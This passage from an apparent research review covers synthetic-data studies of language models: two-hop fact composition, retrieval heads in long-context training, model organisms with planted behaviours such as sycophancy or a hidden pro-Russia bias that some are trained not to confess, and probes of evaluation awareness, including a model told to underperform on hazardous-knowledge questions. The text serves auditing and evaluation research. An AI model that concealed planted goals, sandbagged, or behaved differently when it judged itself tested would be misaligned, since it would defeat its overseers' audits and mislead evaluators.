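The failure with two invented facts could mean that language models cannot combine separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate steps, or it could result from the unusual way these facts were taught. Balesni and colleagues tested these possibilities with semi-synthetic chains, which pair an invented fact with a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned from ordinary text that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no web page could have linked Nadia to Odersky.

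The experiment used 17 types of dataset, each with about 20 invented facts, and 63 kinds of two-hop question. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered over 99% of first-hop questions, about 65% of second-hop questions and roughly 20% of two-hop questions. If errors on the two hops were independent and the model could always combine the two facts, two-hop accuracy would be about 0.99 × 0.65 = 64%, more than three times the actual figure.

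Some of the 20% could be guesses, because a question about a release year or a city has a few likely answers. But a model that had learned only which answers were common would have similar losses on the correct and shuffled answers. The loss on the correct answers was clearly lower, so the model must have used the invented facts.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) repeated the experiment on the same benchmark, which by Shi's count has 18 sets of facts and 1,380 two-hop questions. The table also includes Shi's training method, described below.

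| Two-hop accuracy without written steps | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the invented facts | 8% | 9% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| After Shi's method | 49% | 41% |
| Second hop only, with the real entity named | 67% | 66% |

Llama's score after ordinary fine-tuning was close to the original result, but it answered 8% of the questions correctly without having learned the invented facts. The effect of learning these facts was therefore about nine percentage points in Llama and two in Qwen. The control shows that a model can combine an invented fact with a real one, but this ability may be weak and may vary between models.

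It also does not show which difference between the two experiments matters. The fully synthetic facts used ordinary words such as "Hay" and "Showing" as names, so the model also had to override their usual meanings. These facts covered only spouses and birthplaces, while the semi-synthetic facts covered many subjects. Preliminary tests by Balesni and colleagues suggest that the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the use of paraphrases do not explain the gap.

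### Why the second fact may matter most

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model stores the bridge entity in a form unsuitable for the second lookup. The model learns "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, but as an input when it learns where Hay was born. A two-hop question requires the model to use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, and the two representations may not match. Written reasoning avoids this problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it.

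This does not immediately explain why a real second fact helps, since "Scala" is also an output in the first fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts made of symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some were also used in two-hop questions. The model learned to combine a first fact it had seen only on its own with a second fact it had seen in two-hop questions. It never learned to combine a first fact from the two-hop questions with a second fact it had seen only on its own.

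The model had represented the bridge entity by the fifth layer, so the first hop was not the problem. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer when Zhang and colleagues replaced this representation with one of the same entity taken from another fact.

The upper layers seemed to cause the failure on two-hop questions. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers only pass it on, so the upper layers are not trained to look up facts about a bridge entity. When Zhang and colleagues trained these layers on the neglected facts, presented as activations instead of tokens, accuracy on those questions rose substantially.

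That model was trained on symbols, but *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found a similar failure in a standard transformer on a synthetic corpus. The transformer answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example.

This account fits both of Balesni and colleagues' results. The fine-tuning data contained "Hay was born in Showing" only as a single fact. Pretraining text probably contains many sentences that describe something without naming it and then state a fact about it, so a model might have been trained to use facts about Scala as second hops, but nobody has checked the pretraining data for such sentences.

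Shi finds that ordinary fine-tuning also damages the first hop. Fine-tuning replaces a real fact with a false one, such as that a person is a citizen of Japan, and the two-hop question asks for the head of state of that person's country. On 213 such questions, Qwen 2.5 7B combined its original facts correctly 54% of the time, but only 30% after learning the false ones. The model may have memorised some of the original answers, so the difference may overstate the harm from fine-tuning.

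Qwen begins to use the bridge entity for the second hop in its middle layers. Near the end of this process, its activations were closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, although the model could state the new fact. Shi then replaced the activations at this position with the original model's activations for the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. In one question format, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on how the model had learned the fact.

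The model therefore seems to have stored the new fact as a word to produce, not as an entity that later layers can use. Shi's training method adds a loss term that pulls the activations towards those produced by reading the name. The extra terms that Balesni and colleagues tried targeted the output word or the input word's vector instead, so the failure of those terms does not rule out the mismatch they proposed.

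Shi's results do not necessarily conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the first hop works. Zhang and colleagues' model learned all its facts together in a long training run, and at first it too represented the same entity differently in different facts. A pretrained model that learns a new fact from a few sentences may never get past this stage.

A useful test would ask questions that join a real first fact to an invented second one, which models should fail to answer if Zhang and colleagues are right. Shi's data include questions in which fine-tuning changed only the last fact, and models given ordinary fine-tuning answered 81% to 89% of the questions whose answer was the newly taught word. But each model had just learned to produce that word, and Qwen may have produced it too readily, since it also lost more than half of its correct answers about the same relation for other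 subjects. A fairer test would teach many such facts at once, each with a different answer.

### Long documents at several levels of realism

Synthetic data can also teach a skill that does not depend on remembering the invented facts. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on questions about fictional worlds generated by rules. The models improved on all the real-world multi-hop benchmarks tested. The fictional facts were useless on those benchmarks, so the models must have learned something more general.

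Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, examined what changes inside a model when synthetic data teaches it to find information in long texts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, four times the models' original limit. In one task the models had to find a single fact, in another a chain of three facts, and in a third the two documents out of ten that supported a statement.

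For each task, they made several synthetic versions of the training data, separately varying how the relevant facts were written and what text surrounded them. The facts either kept their real names or used four-character codes. The surrounding text was either varied, much of it written or paraphrased by a language model, or limited to a few repeated sentences such as "The grass is green." In the citation task, they shortened the statements instead of using codes, and took the varied text from other statements on the same topic.

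The least realistic version contained no natural language. For the chain task, it listed dictionaries of codes and asked questions such as "What is the TZAM of the UDPB of the ERQG of KVTJ?" The table gives Llama's scores on the real tasks as F1, which measures how well an answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1.

| Training data | One fact | Three-fact chain | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
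| Symbols only | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Simplified facts, repeated text | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Simplified facts, varied text | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Natural facts, repeated text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Natural facts, varied text | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Real data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Real data gave the best score on every task, but making synthetic data more realistic did not always help. With varied surrounding text, using real names instead of codes raised the score on the chain task by 0.08 and lowered it on the one-fact task by 0.18. The most realistic synthetic data left the model worse at the one-fact task than before fine-tuning. Varied text raised the score on the citation task but slightly lowered it on the chain task.

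Varying realism in steps is a more informative control than comparing only synthetic and real data. The intermediate versions show which property matters for which task, and that the same change can help one task and harm another. Comparing only symbols with real data would have shown only that the symbols were worse.

Real names may have hurt performance on the one-fact task because the model could sometimes answer from memory without searching the text, which is impossible with codes. But this can be only part of the explanation, because the real training data also contain real names and gave by far the best score.

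Real data also varies in how useful it is. When Zhao and colleagues restricted the real chain data to questions from one source, about 11% of the total, Llama scored 0.32, well below the best synthetic version. Varied synthetic data can therefore be more useful than a narrow selection of real data.

The advantage of real data also has exceptions. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention heads of these models. When they fine-tuned all of Llama, the best synthetic citation data gave a slightly higher score than real data, 0.83 compared with 0.81. Mistral did better with real data on the one-fact and citation tasks. On the chain task, it is unclear whether real or synthetic data did better, because the study reports two real-data scores, 0.20 and 0.31, and the best synthetic score, 0.23, falls between them.

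### Similar heads, weaker performance

Zhao and colleagues looked for an explanation in retrieval heads, which find relevant words in a long text and help copy them into the answer. To score a head, they checked its attention as the model generated each token of the answer. The head retrieves a token if it attends most strongly to that same token in the passage containing the answer. Its score on one example is

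retrieval score = answer tokens retrieved by the head ÷ all answer tokens.

If the answer has four tokens and the head retrieves three, its score is 0.75. Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores over many examples and counted every head with an average above zero. For the citation task, where the answer is only a document number, they instead focused on heads that attended to the relevant statements.

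They scored each model on the kind of data it was trained on. The table shows, for Llama on the three-fact chains, how closely the retrieval heads from training on synthetic data matched those from training on real data.

| Training data | Retrieval heads | Share also found with real data | Share of real-data heads found | F1 on real task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols only | 100 | 87% | 67% | 0.32 |
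| Simplified facts, repeated text | 74 | 82% | 47% | 0.34 |
| Simplified facts, varied text | 67 | 87% | 45% | 0.29 |
| Natural facts, repeated text | 112 | 76% | 66% | 0.41 |
| Natural facts, varied text | 94 | 81% | 59% | 0.37 |
| Real data | 129 | – | – | 0.45 |

Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so a randomly chosen head would be in the real-data set only about 13% of the time. The observed overlap is much larger, but fine-tuning may not have created it. Pretrained models already have retrieval heads, and even the real versions of the one-fact and chain tasks produced similar scores across heads, with a cosine similarity of 0.84. Scoring the model before fine-tuning would show how much of the overlap comes from pretraining.

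Synthetic datasets that produced more of the real-data heads generally led to better performance, but the strength of this relationship varied by task. Zhao and colleagues measured it with Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. For Llama, the correlation was 0.22 on the one-fact task, 0.75 on the chain task and 1.00 on the citation task, though the last figure comes from only five synthetic datasets. For Mistral, the correlations were 0.16, 0.40 and 0.82.

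Counting shared heads can also exaggerate the similarity between models trained on synthetic and real data. Fine-tuning Mistral on two of the synthetic citation datasets produced almost 500 retrieval heads each, compared with 91 for real data, and a set that large can easily include most of the 91. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared how strongly the heads scored, and the models whose scores were most similar to those from real training again tended to perform best.

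Llama's score on the chain task depended on more than having the right heads. Symbols and natural facts with repeated text produced about the same share of the real-data heads (67% and 66%), but the model's scores were 0.32 and 0.41, respectively.

To test whether the shared heads worked less well after synthetic training, the researchers ran the same text through a model trained on real data and one trained on synthetic data. They copied the outputs of selected heads from the first model into the second. In the model trained on symbols for the one-fact task, copying the outputs of 71 shared heads raised the score from 0.48 to 0.73. Copying those of the same number of heads found only with real data lowered it to 0.43, and copying those of random heads gave 0.50.

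This suggests that synthetic training affected heads that the real task needs but did not teach the model to use them as effectively. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may pass different information to these heads after synthetic training, so the heads work less reliably on real text than on synthetic text.

The other results are less consistent. Across all three tasks in Llama, copying the shared heads worked best of the three kinds of copying in 11 of 17 comparisons, with one tie. In one model, copying random heads raised the score from 0.41 to 0.70, while copying shared heads raised it only to 0.51. When the researchers fine-tuned all parts of the model, copying heads found only with real data worked best slightly more often than copying shared heads.

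Copying a head's output also transfers the results of the better model's earlier layers. An improvement therefore does not prove that the head itself caused the problem, which could be why copying the outputs of random heads sometimes helped. Copying only the head's attention pattern, while leaving the information it moves unchanged, would test more directly whether synthetic training made the head attend to the wrong positions.

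## Pretrained models fine-tuned to show a planted behaviour

Fine-tuning can also give a model an unusual behaviour, such as flattering every user or favouring one country's interests. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to show such a behaviour so that they can test research methods on it.

Researchers need such models as test cases with a known answer. Nobody has a full list of the unwanted behaviours in an ordinary language model, so if a tool finds none, the tool may have failed or there may have been none to find. With a model organism, researchers can compare the tool's results with the behaviour they planted.

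Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model on synthetic examples that all concern that behaviour. An accidental unwanted behaviour would more likely come from weak patterns scattered through a large and varied dataset. Concentrated synthetic data may leave a much clearer trace in the model, so a tool that relies on this trace could fail on accidental behaviours.

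### The trace of a narrow dataset

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looks for such traces in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that 450°F is the right temperature for baking a cake. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also made them behave badly on other subjects. Six were trained to play a game in which they gave hints about a secret word, and one developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

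The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δ = activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original model

in the middle layer, and averaged it over all the passages. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles the trained topic, this average would contain little information about that topic.

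When Minder and colleagues converted the average differences into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the type of model organism. They also steered the models by adding a multiple of the average difference to the activations during writing. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a steered cake model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

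They then gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. In the table, a grade of at least 2 counts as finding the broad topic, and a grade of at least 4 as a detailed answer.

| Evidence available to GPT-5 | Broad topic found | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
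| 50 questions to the models, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat model left little or no such trace. Yet when Minder and colleagues compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with their base models, GPT-5 did about as well as before, even though the activation differences now included the effects of the chat training.

The likely explanation is overfitting. Every training example shares a topic, so a model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues computed the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, then replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the corresponding part from the original model. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tested, so the replaced part had been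 useful there. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in two models, as expected if they had overfitted. It rose slightly in the third, but about as much as in a control.

If this is right, adding ordinary text should weaken the trace, because the training examples would no longer all share a topic. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 web passages. Even 4,000 passages weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000 the average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting.

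In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 passages removed the trace almost completely, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models showed a milder form of this trade-off. The trace may therefore be weaker partly because the behaviour is weaker. To test this, researchers need models that learned a behaviour in different ways but show it equally often.

### Seven ways to plant the same behaviour

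In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted each of three harmless behaviours in two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The behaviours were stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military subjects.

Their most realistic method, integrated direct preference optimisation (DPO), changes a normal stage of training. DPO is a form of preference training, in which a model receives pairs of responses and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. OLMo's developers published their data for this stage, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat it with some pairs changed or added to make the preferred response show the behaviour. The changed or added pairs made up less than 2.5% of about 378,000.

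The other methods are post-hoc, which means that they fine-tune a model after its preference training:

- Post-hoc DPO uses pairs in which only the preferred response shows the behaviour.
- Transcript training uses chat responses that show the behaviour.
- Document training uses invented texts, such as news articles, advertisements and résumés, that convey the behaviour indirectly.

Each post-hoc method has an unmixed version, with only these examples, and a mixed version, which adds an equal amount of ordinary data. Including integrated DPO, there are seven methods in total.

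Szablewski and colleagues trained 42 models, one for each combination of seven methods, three behaviours and two base models. They also trained the seven OLMo cake models twice more with the data in a different order, and five submarine models once more on newly generated data, for a total of 61.

They then made 96 more models by distillation, in which a student model trains on responses written by a teacher model. The student always came from the other model family, because a student with the same base model as its teacher can pick up traits through hidden signals in the text. Most teachers were model organisms from the original set, but 12 students learned from ordinary models prompted to show the behaviour.

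### Making the comparison fair

One variant might be easier to read with a tool only because it shows its behaviour more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the seven variants for each behaviour showed it about equally often. To measure this, they used 435 prompts on the relevant subject, none of them used in training, and had a language model judge the responses. The table gives the results for the main OLMo models.

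| Behaviour | Before planting | Integrated DPO | Post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines (without document training) | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9–77.5% |

Szablewski and colleagues report that all variants were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one, except the two OLMo cake models trained on documents, which were slightly further below it. Some repeat runs matched less closely, including one in which the integrated cake model stated false facts in 33.6% of responses and the mixed post-hoc DPO model in 24.1%. The matching is also less certain for Italian food, because the judge agreed with the reference labels in only 89% of test cases, compared with 99% for the other two behaviours.

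The next control tested whether the planted behaviour leaked into unrelated subjects, since a model that mentioned submarines in a poem about rain would be easy to catch without any special tool. On 1,000 general prompts, the trained variants in the main results showed their behaviour in 0.14% of responses on average, and none exceeded 1%.

Szablewski and colleagues also checked whether the models' outputs alone revealed the planted behaviour. A language model that was not told the behaviour read responses to 20 unrelated prompts and guessed what was unusual about the model that wrote them. Another language model, which was told the behaviour, scored the guess from 1 to 5. Most variants scored close to 1, but the two OLMo submarine models trained on documents scored much higher. The researchers excluded these two models from the main results, along with their Gemma counterparts and the eight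 students of these four models. They also excluded one other student because its responses were incoherent.

### Four ways to read a behaviour

The main tests all use activation differences between the model organism and an earlier version of the same model, from before the OLMo preference-training stage. Szablewski and colleagues read these differences in four ways:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words.
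- Steering works as it did in Minder and colleagues' study.
- The logit lens converts the difference directly into probabilities for the words in the model's vocabulary.
- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes in how the model represents information from one layer to the next.

For the first two methods, a language model that does not know the planted behaviour has to guess it from the descriptions or the steered text. For the two lenses, the judge knows the behaviour and picks out the relevant words. A high lens score therefore shows that a trace of the behaviour is present, but an investigator who did not already know the behaviour might not recognise it.

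The differences were clearest with the activation oracles. The table shows how often guesses based on the oracles' descriptions were correct, averaged over behaviours and both model families.

| Models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained variants | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained variants | 16.3% |
| Students of integrated DPO models | 4.8% |
| Students of post-hoc DPO models | 6.0% |
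| Students of transcript-trained models | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained models | 21.7% |

The 41.1% average includes the integrated models, so the average for the post-hoc models must be higher. Some of the lowest scores may be barely above noise. Applying the judge for one behaviour to models with a different behaviour gave an estimated false-positive rate of up to 6.4% in one OLMo layer, though 0% in the other.

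Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc models are easier to read partly because their training examples have an unnatural style. A student learns from responses in its teacher's usual style, so it may acquire the behaviour without this stylistic signal. Distillation does not always hide a behaviour. The oracles did well on students of the prompted teachers, but these teachers often showed the behaviour on unrelated subjects, and so did some of their students.

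Integrated DPO also tended to score lowest or second-lowest with steering, but not with the logit lens. The next table shows how much probability the logit lens gave to relevant words in the OLMo models, using the best of three layers for each model.

| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Post-hoc DPO, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
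| Post-hoc DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.1% | – |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | – |

For submarines, the unmixed transcript model was the easiest to read, with a score 20 times that of the integrated model, which was the hardest. Documents left the clearest trace for cakes but almost none for Italian food. The integrated model had the highest score for Italian food, but that score comes from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues describe the logit lens results as no better than noise. Many of the smaller values are also below the noise level they estimated.

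The ranking of methods also changed with the base model. It was similar in OLMo and Gemma for Italian food but clearly different for cakes. "Integrated" training is also less realistic in Gemma than in OLMo, because Gemma's preference data are not public and the researchers instead added OLMo's preference-training stage to a finished Gemma model.

### Mixing, data order and data source

Mixing in ordinary data had no consistent effect once the variants showed their behaviour equally often. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, it substantially lowered the activation oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Among student models, it lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on average when the teacher had trained on transcripts and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had trained on documents. The logit lens more often worked better on the unmixed models, as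 the submarine results show.

These results do not directly contradict those of Minder and colleagues, because the two studies controlled for different things. Minder and colleagues held the number of synthetic documents fixed and let the behaviour weaken, while Szablewski and colleagues matched the behaviour, which sometimes required training mixed models for longer. For example, the mixed post-hoc DPO model for cakes in OLMo saw about 6,750 examples of the behaviour, compared with about 2,700 for the unmixed one. This extra training could restore some of the trace that mixing removes.

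The ordinary data were also less varied than intended. Szablewski and colleagues later found that duplicates made up about 36% of the dataset they used for mixing in all cases except document training.

Variation from the order of the training data seems too small to explain the differences between methods. Across three orderings, the scores for most of the cake models hardly changed, and the other models' scores varied much less than scores differed between methods. But the cake behaviour was generally hard to detect, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The researchers did not repeat the test with a behaviour that was easier to detect.

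The source of the data mattered more. The original submarine examples were semi-synthetic. Most came from existing datasets, with responses that a language model had rewritten to mention submarines. A second set of models was trained on fully synthetic examples, in which a language model wrote both the prompts and the responses. These models showed the behaviour about as often but were generally harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues have not identified which property of the examples made the difference.

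The tools also depended heavily on comparison with an earlier version of the model. For the submarine model trained on unmixed transcripts, the logit lens gave relevant words 68.7% of the probability when applied to the activation difference in the last layer, but only about 0.001% when applied to the model's own activations. Szablewski and colleagues also tested SAEs on the activation differences of 12 Gemma variants, and only one scored above the noise on unrelated prompts.

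### Larger models and more worrying behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found large differences between training methods in much bigger models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a tendency to defer to users who are wrong. They planted each one with either chat transcripts or synthetic documents, then trained the models in one of two ways not to confess it, which gave 56 models.

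An AI agent questioned each model, usually with one additional tool, and made ten guesses about the model's behaviour. Averaged across tools, at least one guess was right in 51.3% of runs for document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% of runs for transcript-trained models with the stronger training.

Tools that read or alter activations also helped only on some models. With the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but made almost no difference on transcript-trained ones. With the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four points on both kinds of model. The most successful tool used another language model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, and needed no access to activations.

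The gap between documents and transcripts is hard to attribute to their format because Sheshadri and colleagues used 40,000 documents, all about the behaviour, but only 6,000 transcripts, half of them ordinary conversations. They also did not match how strongly the models showed their behaviours. In Szablewski and colleagues' more closely matched comparison, documents did not consistently leave a clearer trace than transcripts.

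### Planted and accidental behaviours

Integrated DPO resembles ordinary training more closely than post-hoc fine-tuning does, but its examples are still artificial. The researchers chose the behaviour in advance and used a language model to write or rewrite the responses that taught it. In the cake data, the two responses in a pair differed only in one false fact, a much cleaner signal than most human preferences provide. All the examples were also added at one stage of training, whereas an accidental behaviour could have causes in pretraining and several later stages. In *The model organism lottery*, a post about an earlier version of the study, the researchers say they still expect fully realistic training to give significantly different results.

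The models were also small, and their planted behaviours were harmless. A model with a billion parameters may be unable to carry out a more sophisticated behaviour, such as deliberately hiding what it can do, so these results can't show what trace such a behaviour would leave.

Testing tools on behaviours that nobody planted would help show whether success on model organisms predicts success in a real audit. Researchers could choose a model with public training data and a known behaviour, such as excessive agreement with users. They could then give the model to investigators who do not know about the behaviour, and check whether the tools that worked best on model organisms also work best on this one.

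Researchers could also remove the training examples that seem responsible for the behaviour and retrain the model. If the behaviour disappeared, they would have a version without it for comparison, which auditors of a real model usually lack. Retraining would be expensive, however, and behaviours that people have already noticed may be easier to find than those auditors most need to catch.

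## Test prompts compared with real users' prompts

Researchers usually test for unwanted behaviour with prompts they write themselves, but a model in public use answers whatever its users type. If the model handles the two kinds of prompt differently, test results may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test ("evaluation") from real use ("deployment").

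*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

### How tests differ from real use

Many tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. The questions often have lettered options or another rigid layout, and they tend to cover subjects with clear right and wrong answers, such as school mathematics. Real users ask for travel articles, computer code or advice, and often leave out details the model needs.

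Test prompts and users' prompts also differ in length. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) compared prompts from three benchmarks with the opening messages in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. The median length was 248 characters for the benchmark prompts and 113 for the user messages.

The stakes in a test can also look artificial. A benchmark question has no consequences, while a safety test may describe an extreme situation in a few lines. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) wrote a scenario unlike anything most users would write, in which a model plays chess under the threat of deletion if its rating rises above 1,200.

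A model may also recognise a particular benchmark from its training data. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) therefore treats memorisation of known tests and sensitivity to their format as separate cues.

Each of these differences can change a model's activations, even if the model doesn't represent tests as such, because it represents a text's length, topic and layout. Bolukbasi and colleagues could tell from BERT's activations which of four natural corpora a sentence came from, though the differences between the corpora had nothing to do with testing.

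### Three claims about evaluation awareness

Studies of evaluation awareness can support three different claims:

- The activations differ between test prompts and real ones.
- The model represents the fact that a prompt is a test.
- This representation changes the model's behaviour.

Suppose every test prompt has lettered options and no real prompt does. A probe that detects lettered options will separate the two sets perfectly, but this shows only that the activations differ. To show that the model represents whether a prompt is a test, researchers need test and real prompts that match in format, length and topic. Showing that this representation affects behaviour requires changing it and measuring what the model does.

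They also have to specify the behaviour. A model might label a transcript as a test when asked, mention unprompted that it may be in a test, or refuse more requests, and any of these could happen without the others.

Labelling transcripts on request is the best documented of the three. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which has 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model acts as an agent. Devbunova reports an AUROC of about 0.92 for people on the same benchmark, so the transcripts contain plenty of visible cues.

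### Probes built from contrasting prompts

Asking a model whether a prompt is a test may itself suggest that it is one. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the activations of Llama 3.3 70B.

Their main training set has 203 synthetic questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", which the researchers wrote with the help of a language model. They ran each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. The probe is the direction

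v = average activation with the "test" answer − average activation with the "not a test" answer,

which they rescaled to a standard length. To score a new prompt, they multiplied the activation at each token by v and averaged the results.

The two versions of a question differ only in the answer, so the direction cannot come from prompt length or layout. The researchers also balanced how often each answer was option A or B. But if "Yes" nearly always meant "this is a test", the direction could partly represent agreement.

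Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels prompts as coming from tests or from real use. At the best of the model's 80 layers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816. A probe trained on part of SAD reached 0.829. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The researchers chose the best layer using SAD, so the probes' scores are probably somewhat too high.

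Nguyen and colleagues then applied the 203-question probe to four sets of written deception tests. The probe classified all the prompts about concealed insider trading as test-like, along with 94% of those about deliberately poor performance and 81% of the short role-playing scenarios, but only 37% of another set of scenarios that reward lying. They suggest that the last set may look more realistic because its prompts are concise.

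The probe also mistakenly scored some prompts from the real-use datasets as test-like because they asked for something like the non-repeating numbers in a list. Such a request looks like a benchmark question even when a user wants the answer, so the probe may detect whether a prompt resembles a typical test rather than whether it is one.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour by instructing the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while telling the model in a sentence that it was in real use recovered 83%. But the original instruction had already told the model that it was in a test and should do badly. The model could follow that instruction without using its own representation of tests, so this experiment provides little evidence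 about what the representation does in other cases.

### Does the signal grow with model size?

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 203 questions and SAD prompts on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It reports that evaluation awareness rises with model size, following a power law.

The plots show how far each probe's AUROC is from 0.5, so a probe that gets the labels backwards with an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one with 0.7. The analysis excludes the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, on the grounds of possible contamination by benchmark data. For one model, the result changed substantially with the chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins.

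A larger survey, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), does not show the same pattern. It probed 35 models with Nguyen and colleagues' method, counting some Qwen models twice, once with and once without a reasoning mode. The table gives the AUROC on SAD prompts at each model's best layer.

| Models | 0.6–1 billion parameters | 3–4 billion | 8–12 billion |
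|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, base | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3, instruction-trained | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, base | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, instruction-trained | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3, reasoning off | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Only the instruction-trained Gemma 3 models, which Chaudhary and colleagues included in their study, improve steadily with size. The highest score, 0.86, comes from a model with one billion parameters. Nayan and colleagues did not test models as large as 70 billion parameters, so scores may still rise beyond the range they tested.

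The choice of layer also adds uncertainty. In the model that scored 0.86, the average over all layers was 0.56, and in most of the other models it was close to 0.5. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) warns against taking the sign of such scores at face value, because researchers build the direction from activations at the answer but average the score over a whole prompt. Taking the best layer, or ignoring the sign as Chaudhary and colleagues did, makes a weak or unstable signal look stronger.

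Model size has a clearer, though small, effect on how well models label transcripts when asked. Nayan and colleagues found that AUROC rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction training raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family.

### Separating context from format

In most datasets, the tests have benchmark formatting and the real prompts are conversational. Devbunova broke this link in March 2026 by varying context and format separately, which gives four sets of prompts:

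- **Test context, benchmark format:** ordinary questions from three benchmarks.
- **Real use, conversational format:** opening messages from ShareGPT.
- **Test context, conversational format:** opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark made of dialogues.
- **Real use, benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice or structured word problems.

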